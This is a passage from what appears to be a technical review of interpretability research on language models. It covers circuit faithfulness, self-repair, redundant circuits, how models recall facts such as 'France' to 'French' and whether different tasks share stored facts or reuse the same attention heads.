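A part can also have a large ablation effect without carrying information about the task. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons that Qwen3-0.6B needs for questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. However, replacing the chosen neurons' values with their values from other questions about capitals had almost no effect. Their activations barely change from one question to the next, so zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal that the model needs, but probably no information about any particular country.

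### Several mechanisms in one circuit

Rai and colleagues tested whether a faithful circuit can combine two unrelated mechanisms. They mixed prompts from two tasks and searched for one circuit with EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages over blended prompts. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model must name the object in one of them. These are the faithfulness scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits with the top 5 percent of edges:

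| Prompts used in the search | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. The mixed circuit is mostly a union of these two circuits. Of its edges, 28 percent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the arithmetic one, 55 percent only in the entity-binding one, and 2 percent in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for everything in the dataset.

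A circuit can also fail to transfer between variants of a single task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the complexity, syntax or kind of content, for example by replacing names with letters. They tested each variant's circuit on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored below the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred both ways, 86 one way and 7 neither way. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

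The 7 pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. They also had the least edge overlap. At the median, their two circuits shared 45 percent of the edges found in either one, compared with about 55 percent for the other pairs. A one-way failure may only mean that the harder variant needs extra parts. In one example from Llama, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but the circuit found on sums of two did not handle sums of three.

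Their remedy is to group the prompts before the search:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 percent of the total score.
3. Compress each pattern of edges to 20 numbers, and cluster prompts with similar patterns.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each cluster.

On mixtures of two tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm had no labels. The method also put the two variants into different clusters in all 7 pairs that had failed both ways, and in 4 of these the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

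So grouping helps most where the difference is already large. It relies on the same approximate edge scores as the search, so errors in the scores can produce false groups. In the tests within a task, Rai and colleagues also had to tell the algorithm how many variants there were, because otherwise it split the data too finely. They treat the clusters as hypotheses, and a person still has to work out what the prompts in a cluster have in common.

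### Stability across subtasks

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* measures how consistently a model does a task by comparing the circuits for different parts of it. For each subtask, it ranks all the edges by how much ablating them changes performance, without choosing which edges to keep. The similarity of two subtasks is the rank correlation between their lists, and stability is the average correlation over pairs of subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, stability is the lowest of these averages.

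The paper divides addition in Gemma 2 2B into 64 subtasks by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each number. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 gives about five families, including one for sums with the longer number first and another for sums with the longer number second. The model also gets 70 percent of sums right when a six-digit number comes before a two-digit one, but 47 percent in the opposite order, so it apparently does not make full use of the fact that order doesn't matter in addition. However, the number of families depends heavily on the threshold, and at 0.4 all 64 subtasks form a single family.

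Whether a circuit should stay stable when the input changes depends on whether the change can affect the answer. In expressions such as "not (True)", the parentheses do not affect the answer, yet phi-1.5 used measurably different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40 percent when they were added. In expressions that combine "not" and "and", parentheses can change the answer, so different circuits are appropriate, and the model's performance was steadier.

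Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy and circuit stability on questions about sports in two larger models. The subtasks in this experiment were random fifths of the dataset, so the higher stability may only reflect less noisy edge scores. All of these findings are correlations, and the paper does not change a circuit's stability directly to test whether accuracy also changes.

### Self-repair

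When part of a model is ablated, other parts sometimes compensate, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect. The best-known example is the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that one of these heads directly contributed +0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and +0.21 after the main name movers were removed.

It is tempting to think of a backup as a spare part that switches on when the main part fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of self-repair is the release of an opposition that was there all along. They studied models that judge statements true or false, where one or two neurons carry about half of the total effect. They varied the signal λ in these neurons from +1, its normal value, through 0, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, to −1, its value for the opposite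 answer. They then fitted a straight line to the contribution E of each later part:

E(λ) = own + γλ

If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the part contributes −0.5 in the intact model and +0.5 once the signal is gone. The part follows the same rule in both cases, though in an ablation experiment it would appear to have changed its behavior to compensate for the missing signal.

In four models, 68 of the 81 parts tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The fitted lines also predicted results at values of λ that Ahmad and colleagues had left out, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91. In the IOI circuit, 7 of the 10 heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes. The 81 parts all promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other tasks.

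Release of opposition may not be the whole explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Copy suppression, in which some heads make a token that the model is about to copy less likely, fell almost to zero, as Ahmad and colleagues' account predicts, and the backup heads' net contribution grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce this growth, so the backup heads were probably responding to changes that reached them through other parts of the model.

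### AND, OR and additive gates

Self-repair is one case of a wider problem in which the effect of one part can depend on the state of another. Chen and colleagues describe three simple kinds of dependence. Suppose a part B has two inputs, A₁ and A₂, and B's value is 1 on the main prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. The table shows how much B changes when an experiment alters only A₁.

| Gate | Corrupt A₁ in the clean run | Restore A₁ in the corrupted run |
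|---|---|---|
| AND: B needs both inputs | 1 | 0 |
| OR: B needs either input | 0 | 1 |
| Additive: each input supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Most search methods corrupt edges in the clean run, so they can miss OR gates. EAP scores each edge separately and finds neither of the gate's inputs. ACDC keeps only one, so its circuit is faithful but incomplete, like {A} in the earlier example.

Chen and colleagues search for a circuit's edges twice, once by corrupting and once by restoring. Edges found only by corrupting belong to AND gates, edges found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and edges found both ways are additive. The two searches must be equally strict, or some additive edges end up in the wrong group. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect paths with different functions that are all necessary.

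Parts of real circuits are rarely so clear-cut. Yavuz measured the effect of every combination of 12 neurons on two-hop questions in three small models. The sum of the neurons' individual effects, scaled by one overall factor, explained 84 to 90 percent of the variation, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted strongly. But Yavuz chose the neurons for their individual effects, which would tend to exclude inputs to an OR gate.

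To account for interactions between attention heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' algorithm, JuntaLearner, scores heads by testing them in sets. It draws sets of heads, patches each set with values from the contrast prompt and measures the loss in logit difference. Heads in sets that cause a large loss when patched become more likely to appear in the next draw. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only together, and then shrink to separate the important heads from the rest. The algorithm can also hold some later heads at their normal values so that they cannot compensate for the patched ones. In the IOI circuit, this reverses a misleading ranking by raising the main name movers' score from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowering the backup name movers' score from 0.74 to 0.60.

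They tested the method on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each score below is an average over circuit sizes, weighted toward small circuits. The last column subtracts the damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks.

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Kill minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and score | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
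| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The gain over EAP-IG is large, but the gain over real patching is tiny unless the settings are tuned. The top row favors the method because it uses the best settings for each score separately. The clearer advantage over real patching is speed on the largest model, where training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head. On the two smaller models, training was slower than patching. Starting with large sets improved all three scores in every model. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama, and improved only the last score in Qwen3. The experiments covered only attention heads, so they did not test how well the method handles interactions among MLP neurons.

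### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Because of redundancy, several circuits may pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) checked all candidate explanations in small networks and found multiple circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* found largely different circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small by penalising each new search for reusing edges from earlier ones. Two circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt but shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6 percent accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

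The paper argues that these are alternative mechanisms already active in the intact model, unlike backups that activate only after a failure. The evidence for this is mixed. Removing either circuit cut accuracy to about 46 percent, even though most of the other circuit's edges remained, so unlike A and B in the toy example, the two are not independent. The test is also lenient, because a circuit only has to rank one name above another. When IOI circuits found by a different search method had to match the model's full output probabilities, the lowest overlap between them rose from 6 to 34 percent.

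Makou and colleagues reply that circuits can look different and still do the same computation. They studied a copying task in which a sequence of words appears twice and the model must predict the word that followed it the first time. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data and extracted 75 circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands overlapped by 37 percent on average, while circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped by only 39 percent. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the circuits are specialised.

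They then added the edges that appeared in only one band's circuit to the core that all the circuits shared. Across the models, these edges helped on other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own band. As a control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests did detect the difference. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable versions of a mechanism.

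Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, argues that the different circuits found for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small are not interchangeable. Mahale ran the circuit search with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their edges. About 48 percent of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44 percent mainly in late ones. Pairs of circuits agreed on whether the answer was right for 60 percent of prompts, but this was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

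That conclusion is probably too strong for good circuits. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy at the low end was 51 percent, no better than guessing. Two circuits at that level will not agree more often than chance. The most accurate circuits were right about 95 percent of the time and agreed on 92 percent of prompts, so their low kappa means only that their few errors were on different prompts. Makou and colleagues' circuits, by contrast, recovered at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Mahale's results still show that two analysts with defensible settings can publish contradictory accounts of where a behaviour takes place.

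Single neurons can be redundant too. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a first-hop question into a two-hop question, which often made the model answer with the bridge entity. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two non-overlapping subsets of those neurons could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had a modest preference for the correct answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the cutoff between modest and strong after seeing some of the data, but the pattern is plausible because a strong preference takes more neurons to overturn, so 12 neurons offer fewer separate ways to do it.

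## How does a model recall one fact, and do all tasks use the same copy?

A model that completes "The official language of France is" with "French" has recalled one fact. Researchers can trace this recall fairly well in older models, from the subject through the relation to the answer. But the same model may also be able to pick French from a list of four languages, or judge whether a statement about France's language is true. It is much less clear whether all these tasks use the same stored copy of the fact.

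### From "France" to "French"

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Their account of the France prompt would be as follows.

1. In the early layers, MLP blocks add information about France at the position of the word "France". The residual stream there comes to hold many attributes of the country, not only its language.
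2. Information about the relation, "official language", moves to the last position, the word "is".
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position attend to "France" and bring over the attribute that the relation calls for.

The evidence for the order of these stages comes from attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another across a band of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, blocking attention from the last position to the subject cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. In earlier layers, blocking attention from the last position to the other words cut that probability by 35 to 45 percent.

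To study the first stage, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last token of the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor". They then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose to nearly 50 percent in the later layers. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP blocks reduced it by about 88 percent, while zeroing attention in the same way reduced it by less than 30 percent.

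For the last stage, they examined what each attention layer added at the final position. In at least one layer, the top token in that contribution was the model's eventual answer on 68.2 percent of the prompts, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP blocks. Just before this extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so the heads were selecting one attribute from many. In GPT-2, 30 percent of the extractions involved a head whose own weights map the subject's tokens to the answer. The model may therefore not store everything in one place, even for one fact and one way of asking.

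About a third of the prompts showed no extraction by attention, so models probably have other ways to recall facts. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that the logit lens is least reliable in early layers. The separate roles of MLP blocks and attention may be particular to one family of models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the key role of early MLP blocks in GPT-type models but found that recall in Qwen-type models depends more on attention.

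### Mover heads and relation heads

Yao and colleagues added detail to this outline by searching GPT-2 medium for a circuit for each of 14 kinds of knowledge. They used ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, but they replaced each edge's contribution with zero instead of its value on a contrast prompt. They measured the effect by how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

Two types of attention head stand out in these circuits. Mover heads attend from the last position to the subject and bring over information about it. Relation heads attend to the words that express the relation and promote tokens that fit it. Mixture heads do some of both. These are the main parts that Yao and colleagues describe for the France prompt:

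| Part | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, head 14 | relation head | promotes languages such as "Arabic" and feeds the mover head in layer 14 |
| Layer 14, head 13 | relation head | promotes "language" and "Language" |
| Layer 14, head 7 | mover head | brings over information from "France", already including "French" |
| Layer 17, MLP block | – | combines these inputs, after which "French" is the top token |
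| Layer 18, head 14 | relation head | helps to raise the probability of "French" further |
| Layer 20, head 6 | mover head | helps to raise the probability of "French" further |

Ablating a mover head made languages of the wrong countries ("Italian", "English" and "Spanish") more likely. Ablating a relation head instead made words that aren't languages, such as "a" and "that", more likely. This is what we would expect if the mover head supplies information about the subject and the relation head supplies the kind of answer required.

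Yao and colleagues think extraction fits better than the earlier suggestion that the mover head carries "France" to the last position, where an MLP block converts it into "French". The head's output already contains "French", and the probability of "France" at the last position stays near zero. They differ from Geva and colleagues on the timing, because the rank of "French" improved gradually through the early and middle layers.

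Recall can also go wrong at the extraction stage. For the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" built up in the earlier layers, but a mover head in layer 15 brought over "Malaysian", and the model gave the wrong answer.

### Can a circuit recall more than the whole model?

Yao and colleagues measured performance with Hit@10, the share of prompts on which the correct token is among the model's top ten predictions. On the facts used to build the circuits, the circuits averaged 0.73 and the full model 0.98. The model's score is high because the researchers selected facts that it already knew. But on separate test facts, the circuits scored slightly higher than the model, 0.47 against 0.44. Yao and colleagues suggest that noise from the rest of the network had been masking knowledge present in the circuit.

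| Relation | Model, construction facts | Circuit, construction facts | Model, test facts | Circuit, test facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's language | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Landmark's country | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country's capital city | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Gender associated with an occupation | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
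| Average of all 14 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The circuits scored higher than the full model on five of the 14 relations, the same on five and lower on four. The full model scored 0.50 or less on all five relations where the circuits did better. The capital-city circuit was perfect on the facts used to build it but scored 0.00 on the test facts. The full model also scored 0.00 on those test facts, so the test cannot show whether the circuit captures how the model recalls capitals.

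A circuit may also score well on Hit@10 without recalling anything about the country. If it promoted the ten most common languages for every country, it would do well on official languages but fail on capitals, because almost every country has a different capital. Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 throughout, which rules out chance but not this explanation. The circuits do contain relation heads that promote languages in general, so it seems premature to conclude that they hold knowledge the full model cannot use.

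### How recall circuits form during training

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) tracked these circuits as models learned new facts. They continued pretraining four models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, on invented biographies of 50,000 people. Each biography gave a birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. A fifth of the people were real celebrities with invented details, and the models learned facts about them more easily than facts about the fictional people.

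At each checkpoint, Ou and colleagues found circuits with EAP-IG and measured how concentrated the edges' importance was. If P(e) is edge e's share of the total importance, the entropy of the circuit is

H = −Σ P(e) log P(e)

Four equally important edges have an entropy of 1.39. If one edge has 85 percent of the importance and the other three have 5 percent each, the entropy is 0.59. In all four models, entropy fell quickly at first, then more slowly. The decline slowed after seven epochs (passes through the data) in GPT-2 small, four in GPT-2 medium and one in the other two models.

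They call the period before the turning point formation and the period after it optimisation. In the two GPT-2 models, mover heads were almost absent at the start and multiplied during formation, mostly in the middle and later layers, while relation heads declined. After the turning point, the mix of heads stayed roughly constant but the circuits kept improving.

To test whether the change in layout mattered, the researchers ran the set of edges from one checkpoint with the weights from others. In GPT-2 small, layouts from after the turning point ended up performing 54 percent better on average than layouts from before it, so the later gains depended on having the right edges.

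Ou and colleagues conclude that circuits develop from deep to shallow, with later layers first learning to extract attributes and early layers then learning to enrich the subject. The counts of mover heads directly support the claim about later layers. The claim about early layers is more of an inference, based on performance improving while the layout stayed stable.

They also found that circuits identified using people who appeared once in the training text did about as well on frequently mentioned people as circuits identified using the frequent ones. This suggests that the model uses the same circuit for the facts of one relation, and that it fails on rare facts because it represents them poorly. However, the circuits were large, with 8,000 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, which makes it easier for one circuit to cover many facts.

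### One fact, six tasks

All of the work above tests recall by having the model complete a sentence. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked whether a fact learned in one task is available in others. If all tasks use the same stored copy of a fact, a model that can complete "The capital city of France is" and can do multiple choice should also be able to choose Paris from a list.

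They followed 230 facts from five relations through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. A fact emerges on a task at the first checkpoint where the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for chance, exceeds 0.6. The task itself emerges when at least 25 percent of the facts have done so. For a fact f and a task t, the shared-store hypothesis predicts

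E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, any other task), E(t))

where E is the training step of emergence. Suppose a fact emerges on sentence completion at step 90,000 and multiple choice emerges as a task at step 99,000. The fact should then work in multiple choice by step 99,000. If it first works there at step 200,000, the prediction has failed.

| Task | When the task emerged | Facts that emerged by the expected step |
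|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | step 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | step 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Choosing the wrong answer | step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| Judging a statement true or false | long-context training, after the main stage | 65.3% |

Overall, the prediction failed for 47.9 percent of the 1,031 fact–task pairs that could test it, and for 50.3 percent in a 32B model. Changing the 0.6 threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference in the 7B model. In the 32B model, the stricter threshold lowered the failure rate to 33.5 percent.

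This is good evidence against a store that makes a fact available to every task at once, but weaker evidence against a shared store in which facts can be strong or weak. Recognising Paris among four cities takes less knowledge than producing it, so a model could pass the first test and fail the second if the fact is weakly stored. The failures tend to fit this explanation. When a fact had emerged on multiple choice or on choosing the wrong answer, it emerged on time on other tasks, apart from true-or-false judgements, in only 3 to 42 percent of cases. For facts that had emerged on one of the three tasks that require producing the answer, the range was 40 to 90 percent. But varying strength probably does not explain everything, because many facts failed to transfer even between tasks that require producing the answer.

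Elhelo and colleagues also tried to predict the log-probability of each correct answer by adding one number for the fact and one for the task. In the final model, the combination of fact and task explained a further 23 percent of the variance, which they take as evidence against a shared store. But a shared store can produce the same kind of effect, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Suppose each fact has a strength of 0 or 4, each task has an ease of 0 or 4, and a logistic function turns their sum into a probability. On the hard task, the weak fact has a probability of 0.5 and the strong one 0.982, so their log-probabilities differ by 0.67. On the easy task, the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.9997, and the difference is only 0.02. The strong fact's advantage therefore depends on the task, even though both tasks use the same stored strength.

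### Separate parts for separate tasks

The second half of the study looks inside four finished models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each fact and task, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask that selects a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons. They also added two-hop questions, such as asking for the capital of the country that contains a given landmark. The loss has four terms:

loss = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + 10 × sparsity

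- Necessity is low when zeroing the selected parts brings the probability of the correct answer down to chance.
- Sufficiency is low when the selected parts can restore the answer. The researchers replace "France" with meaningless characters such as "xx", then patch in the parts' values from the original prompt.
- Specificity is low when neither intervention affects the same fact in other tasks or other facts in the same task.
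- Sparsity is low when the mask selects few parts.

They then tested each mask on wordings they had not used in training. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the selected parts cut accuracy on the target pair by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the task. No other accuracy changed by more than 8 percent. Patching restored 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost by hiding the subject. In the 27B model, accuracy fell by 10 to 93 percent on the target pairs and changed by at most 2 percent on other pairs.

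The main experiment did not allow two tasks to use the same part of the model for one fact. When Elhelo and colleagues dropped this rule, the masks still barely overlapped. On average, two tasks' masks shared about 5 percent of the neurons in either mask, compared with 0.4 percent for random sets of neurons from the same layers.

Some tasks were harder to separate than others. The researchers measured this by averaging three numbers, each of which is 0 for a perfectly isolated encoding: the share of the target's performance that remains after ablation, the change in performance on other facts, and the change in performance on other tasks. If ablation leaves 20 percent of the target's performance and changes performance on other facts by 4 percent and on other tasks by 6 percent, the score is (0.20 + 0.04 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.10. Tasks that involve choosing or judging an answer averaged 0.21, compared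 with 0.11 for tasks that involve producing one.

These results do not directly explain why facts failed to carry over between tasks during training. The masks cover only facts that the models could already use in every task tested, and the training experiment used different models. The masks are also better suited to finding neurons than heads, because each head adds about as much to the sparsity term as a hundred neurons do. In Gemma-2-9B, the masks trained without the no-sharing rule contained no heads.

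### A shared store with separate readouts

The natural alternative explanation is that the model stores each fact once and has separate machinery for reading it out in each task. Elhelo and colleagues argue that, if this were so, ablating the store should damage the fact in every task, and ablating a task's readout should damage every fact in that task. Ablations with their masks had neither effect. They add that a readout that works only for one fact in one task already encodes which fact it serves, so calling it storage or readout doesn't change their conclusion.

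This reply shows that the masks do not simply pick out the store or a general readout, but the model could still have a shared store, because training penalised the masks for selecting one. If some neurons support the France fact in every task, zeroing them changes the answers in every task, so the specificity term steers the search away from them.

A mask can look specific to one task even if it includes a neuron that both tasks use. Suppose the correct answer leads by 4 logits on both an open question and a multiple-choice question. Neuron A contributes 3 to the lead in both tasks, while neuron B contributes 2 on the open question and −2 on multiple choice. If their effects add, removing both neurons changes the lead to −1 on the open question and 3 on multiple choice, so only the open question is answered wrongly.

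| | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 4 |
| Without A | 1 | 1 |
| Without A and B | −1, wrong | 3, right |

Ablating the pair destroys performance on one task and leaves the other intact, even though A contributes equally to both. A search over hundreds of thousands of neurons has many chances to find such combinations.

It also matters whether a part of the model holds the answer or only helps find it. A neuron that responds to France on open questions could direct the model to a shared record without containing "French". The patching test does not rule this out, because the patched values might restore only the country's identity, leaving the rest of the model to look up the language.

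Elhelo and colleagues tested the masks on new wordings, which rules out masks that work only on the training prompts. A more informative control would be to divide the wordings of one task into two arbitrary groups and train a mask to affect only one of them. If this produced equally separate masks, the separation would have little to do with tasks. Elhelo and colleagues leave to future work how many such subsets exist within a task. There is reason to expect more than one, since *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found largely different circuits for a single task by penalising overlap.

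In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence for a shared part. They looked for "entity cells", single neurons tied to one person, place or organisation. They gave the model varied prompts about each of 200 well-known entities, standardised the activations, and scored every neuron by dividing the square of its average activation by its standard deviation. A neuron with an average of 6 scores 18 if its standard deviation is 2, but 6 if its standard deviation is 6. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six layers for 99 percent of the entities.

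Multiplying the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12 percent of normal, while recall about Donald Trump stayed above 99 percent. The neurons for 131 of the 200 entities passed a similar test. Reversing a neuron's signal is a stronger intervention than removing it, so these results may overstate how much the model normally relies on one neuron.

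In the opposite experiment, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector there to an average over entities, and activated the cells for the right entity. The correct answer then appeared among the top five tokens on 63.3 percent of the questions the model could normally answer, compared with 1.8 percent when they used another entity's cell. Activating a single neuron was usually enough. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which probably inflates the result. The effects were weaker in the six other models they tested.

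An early neuron that provides access to many facts about Obama fits the first stage of recall well. Elhelo and colleagues' masks would also tend not to include such a neuron. Both results could be true if early layers identify the subject in the same way for every task and later parts depend on the question. Yona and colleagues tested recall mainly with open questions, so it is uncertain whether the same neurons also matter for multiple-choice questions and true-or-false judgements.

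Tests of larger models also suggest that when a model fails to recall a fact, it has often stored the fact but can't access it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts, yet they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. Models also did worse on questions that reverse a fact, such as which band played its first gig at a certain club, but not when they could pick the answer from a list.

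One stored record that is hard to retrieve from some directions would be a simple explanation for this pattern, but a separate encoding for multiple choice would produce the same answers. Calderon and colleagues observed only the models' answers, so their results can't distinguish between the two.

### Recovering a fact with chain of thought

Elhelo and colleagues reasoned that if a model has several encodings of a fact, writing out intermediate steps might let it use one that a direct answer does not. They repeated their ablations while allowing up to 200 tokens of reasoning. These are the drops in accuracy on questions about which country a landmark is in, for Gemma-2-9B:

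| Parts ablated | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Those for the task being tested | 20–72% | 12–30% |
| Those for the most damaging other task | at most 8% | 11–31% |

Chain-of-thought reasoning recovered much of what the ablation had removed, but it also made the model more vulnerable to removing components used for another task. Both results are consistent with chain of thought drawing on several encodings. The other models and datasets showed similar patterns.

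However, the comparison is not quite even, because the researchers trained the masks only on direct answers, to damage them in one task and protect them in the others. Ablating almost any set of parts chosen this way might do less damage to the target task, and more to the other tasks, once the model starts to reason. Chain of thought also adds many more tokens for the ablation to disturb. The experiment does show that zeroing the parts a direct answer needs often leaves the fact recoverable, which is a problem for anyone trying to erase a fact by targeting one way of asking for it.

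Chain of thought can also help recall without using a separate copy. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to match the reasoning's length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of factual questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. Using the sentence only once helped less, so at least part of the gain came from the extra computation. More filler helped only up to a point, about 2,000 tokens on the first set, and never matched real reasoning.

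The content of the reasoning accounted for most of the remaining benefit. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had written in its reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit. Recalling related facts seems to make the target fact easier to recall, and this could happen whether the model stores one copy of that fact or several.

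## Do different tasks use the same parts of a model?

Two tasks can share parts of a model even when they have no facts in common. For example, an attention head that copies a name from the prompt might also copy a colour. If such sharing is common, researchers could explain many tasks with a limited number of reusable parts, rather than needing a separate explanation for each new task. The evidence is mixed, largely because the amount of sharing depends on the size of the parts being compared.

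### One circuit for names and colours

The best-known case of reuse comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compares two tasks in GPT-2 medium. In the IOI task, the model must pick the name that occurs only once. In the other task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always answers with one of the three colours, but it is right only 49.6 percent of the time.

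Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits by hand, using path patching between attention heads. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word (the second "John" or the second "pencil") and late mover heads copy a word from the list. The step in between differs. In IOI, inhibition heads make the mover heads attend less to the repeated name. In the colour task, "content gatherer" heads bring information about the object in question to the last position, which makes the mover heads attend more to its colour. Blocking the content gatherer heads from attending to the question reduced accuracy to 35 percent, about the same as guessing among three colours.

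The IOI and colour-task circuits contain 32 heads in total, and 25 of them (78 percent) belong to both. The other seven are three inhibition heads and a negative mover head in IOI, and three content gatherer heads in the colour task. Other circuits overlapped less with these two. The year-comparison circuit in the same model had 18 components and shared three with IOI and four with the colour task. A circuit for naming capitals shared 4 of its 16 components with both tasks, all of them mover heads. The heads that copy names and colours therefore also seem to extract a capital from the position of the country.

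Overlap shows that the same heads matter in both tasks, but the heads could still do different things in each. To test this, Merullo and colleagues tried to correct the model's errors on the colour task. The inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they spread their attention over all three colours, including the right one. The researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention evenly between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and no answer that had been right became wrong. Editing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5 percent, and editing only the negative mover head gave 78.1 percent.

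The accuracy by itself proves little, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head also lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours was bound to help. The mover heads, which the researchers did not edit, provide better evidence. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percent on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Both changes are expected from the IOI circuit, so the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads apparently works the same way in both tasks, which a count of shared heads could not have shown.

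It is less clear that larger models reuse the same heads. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects in each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, four of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads in the colour task. A larger model may have more heads that can do the same job, so comparing only the top heads could miss some of what the tasks have in common.

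### Consistency and specificity

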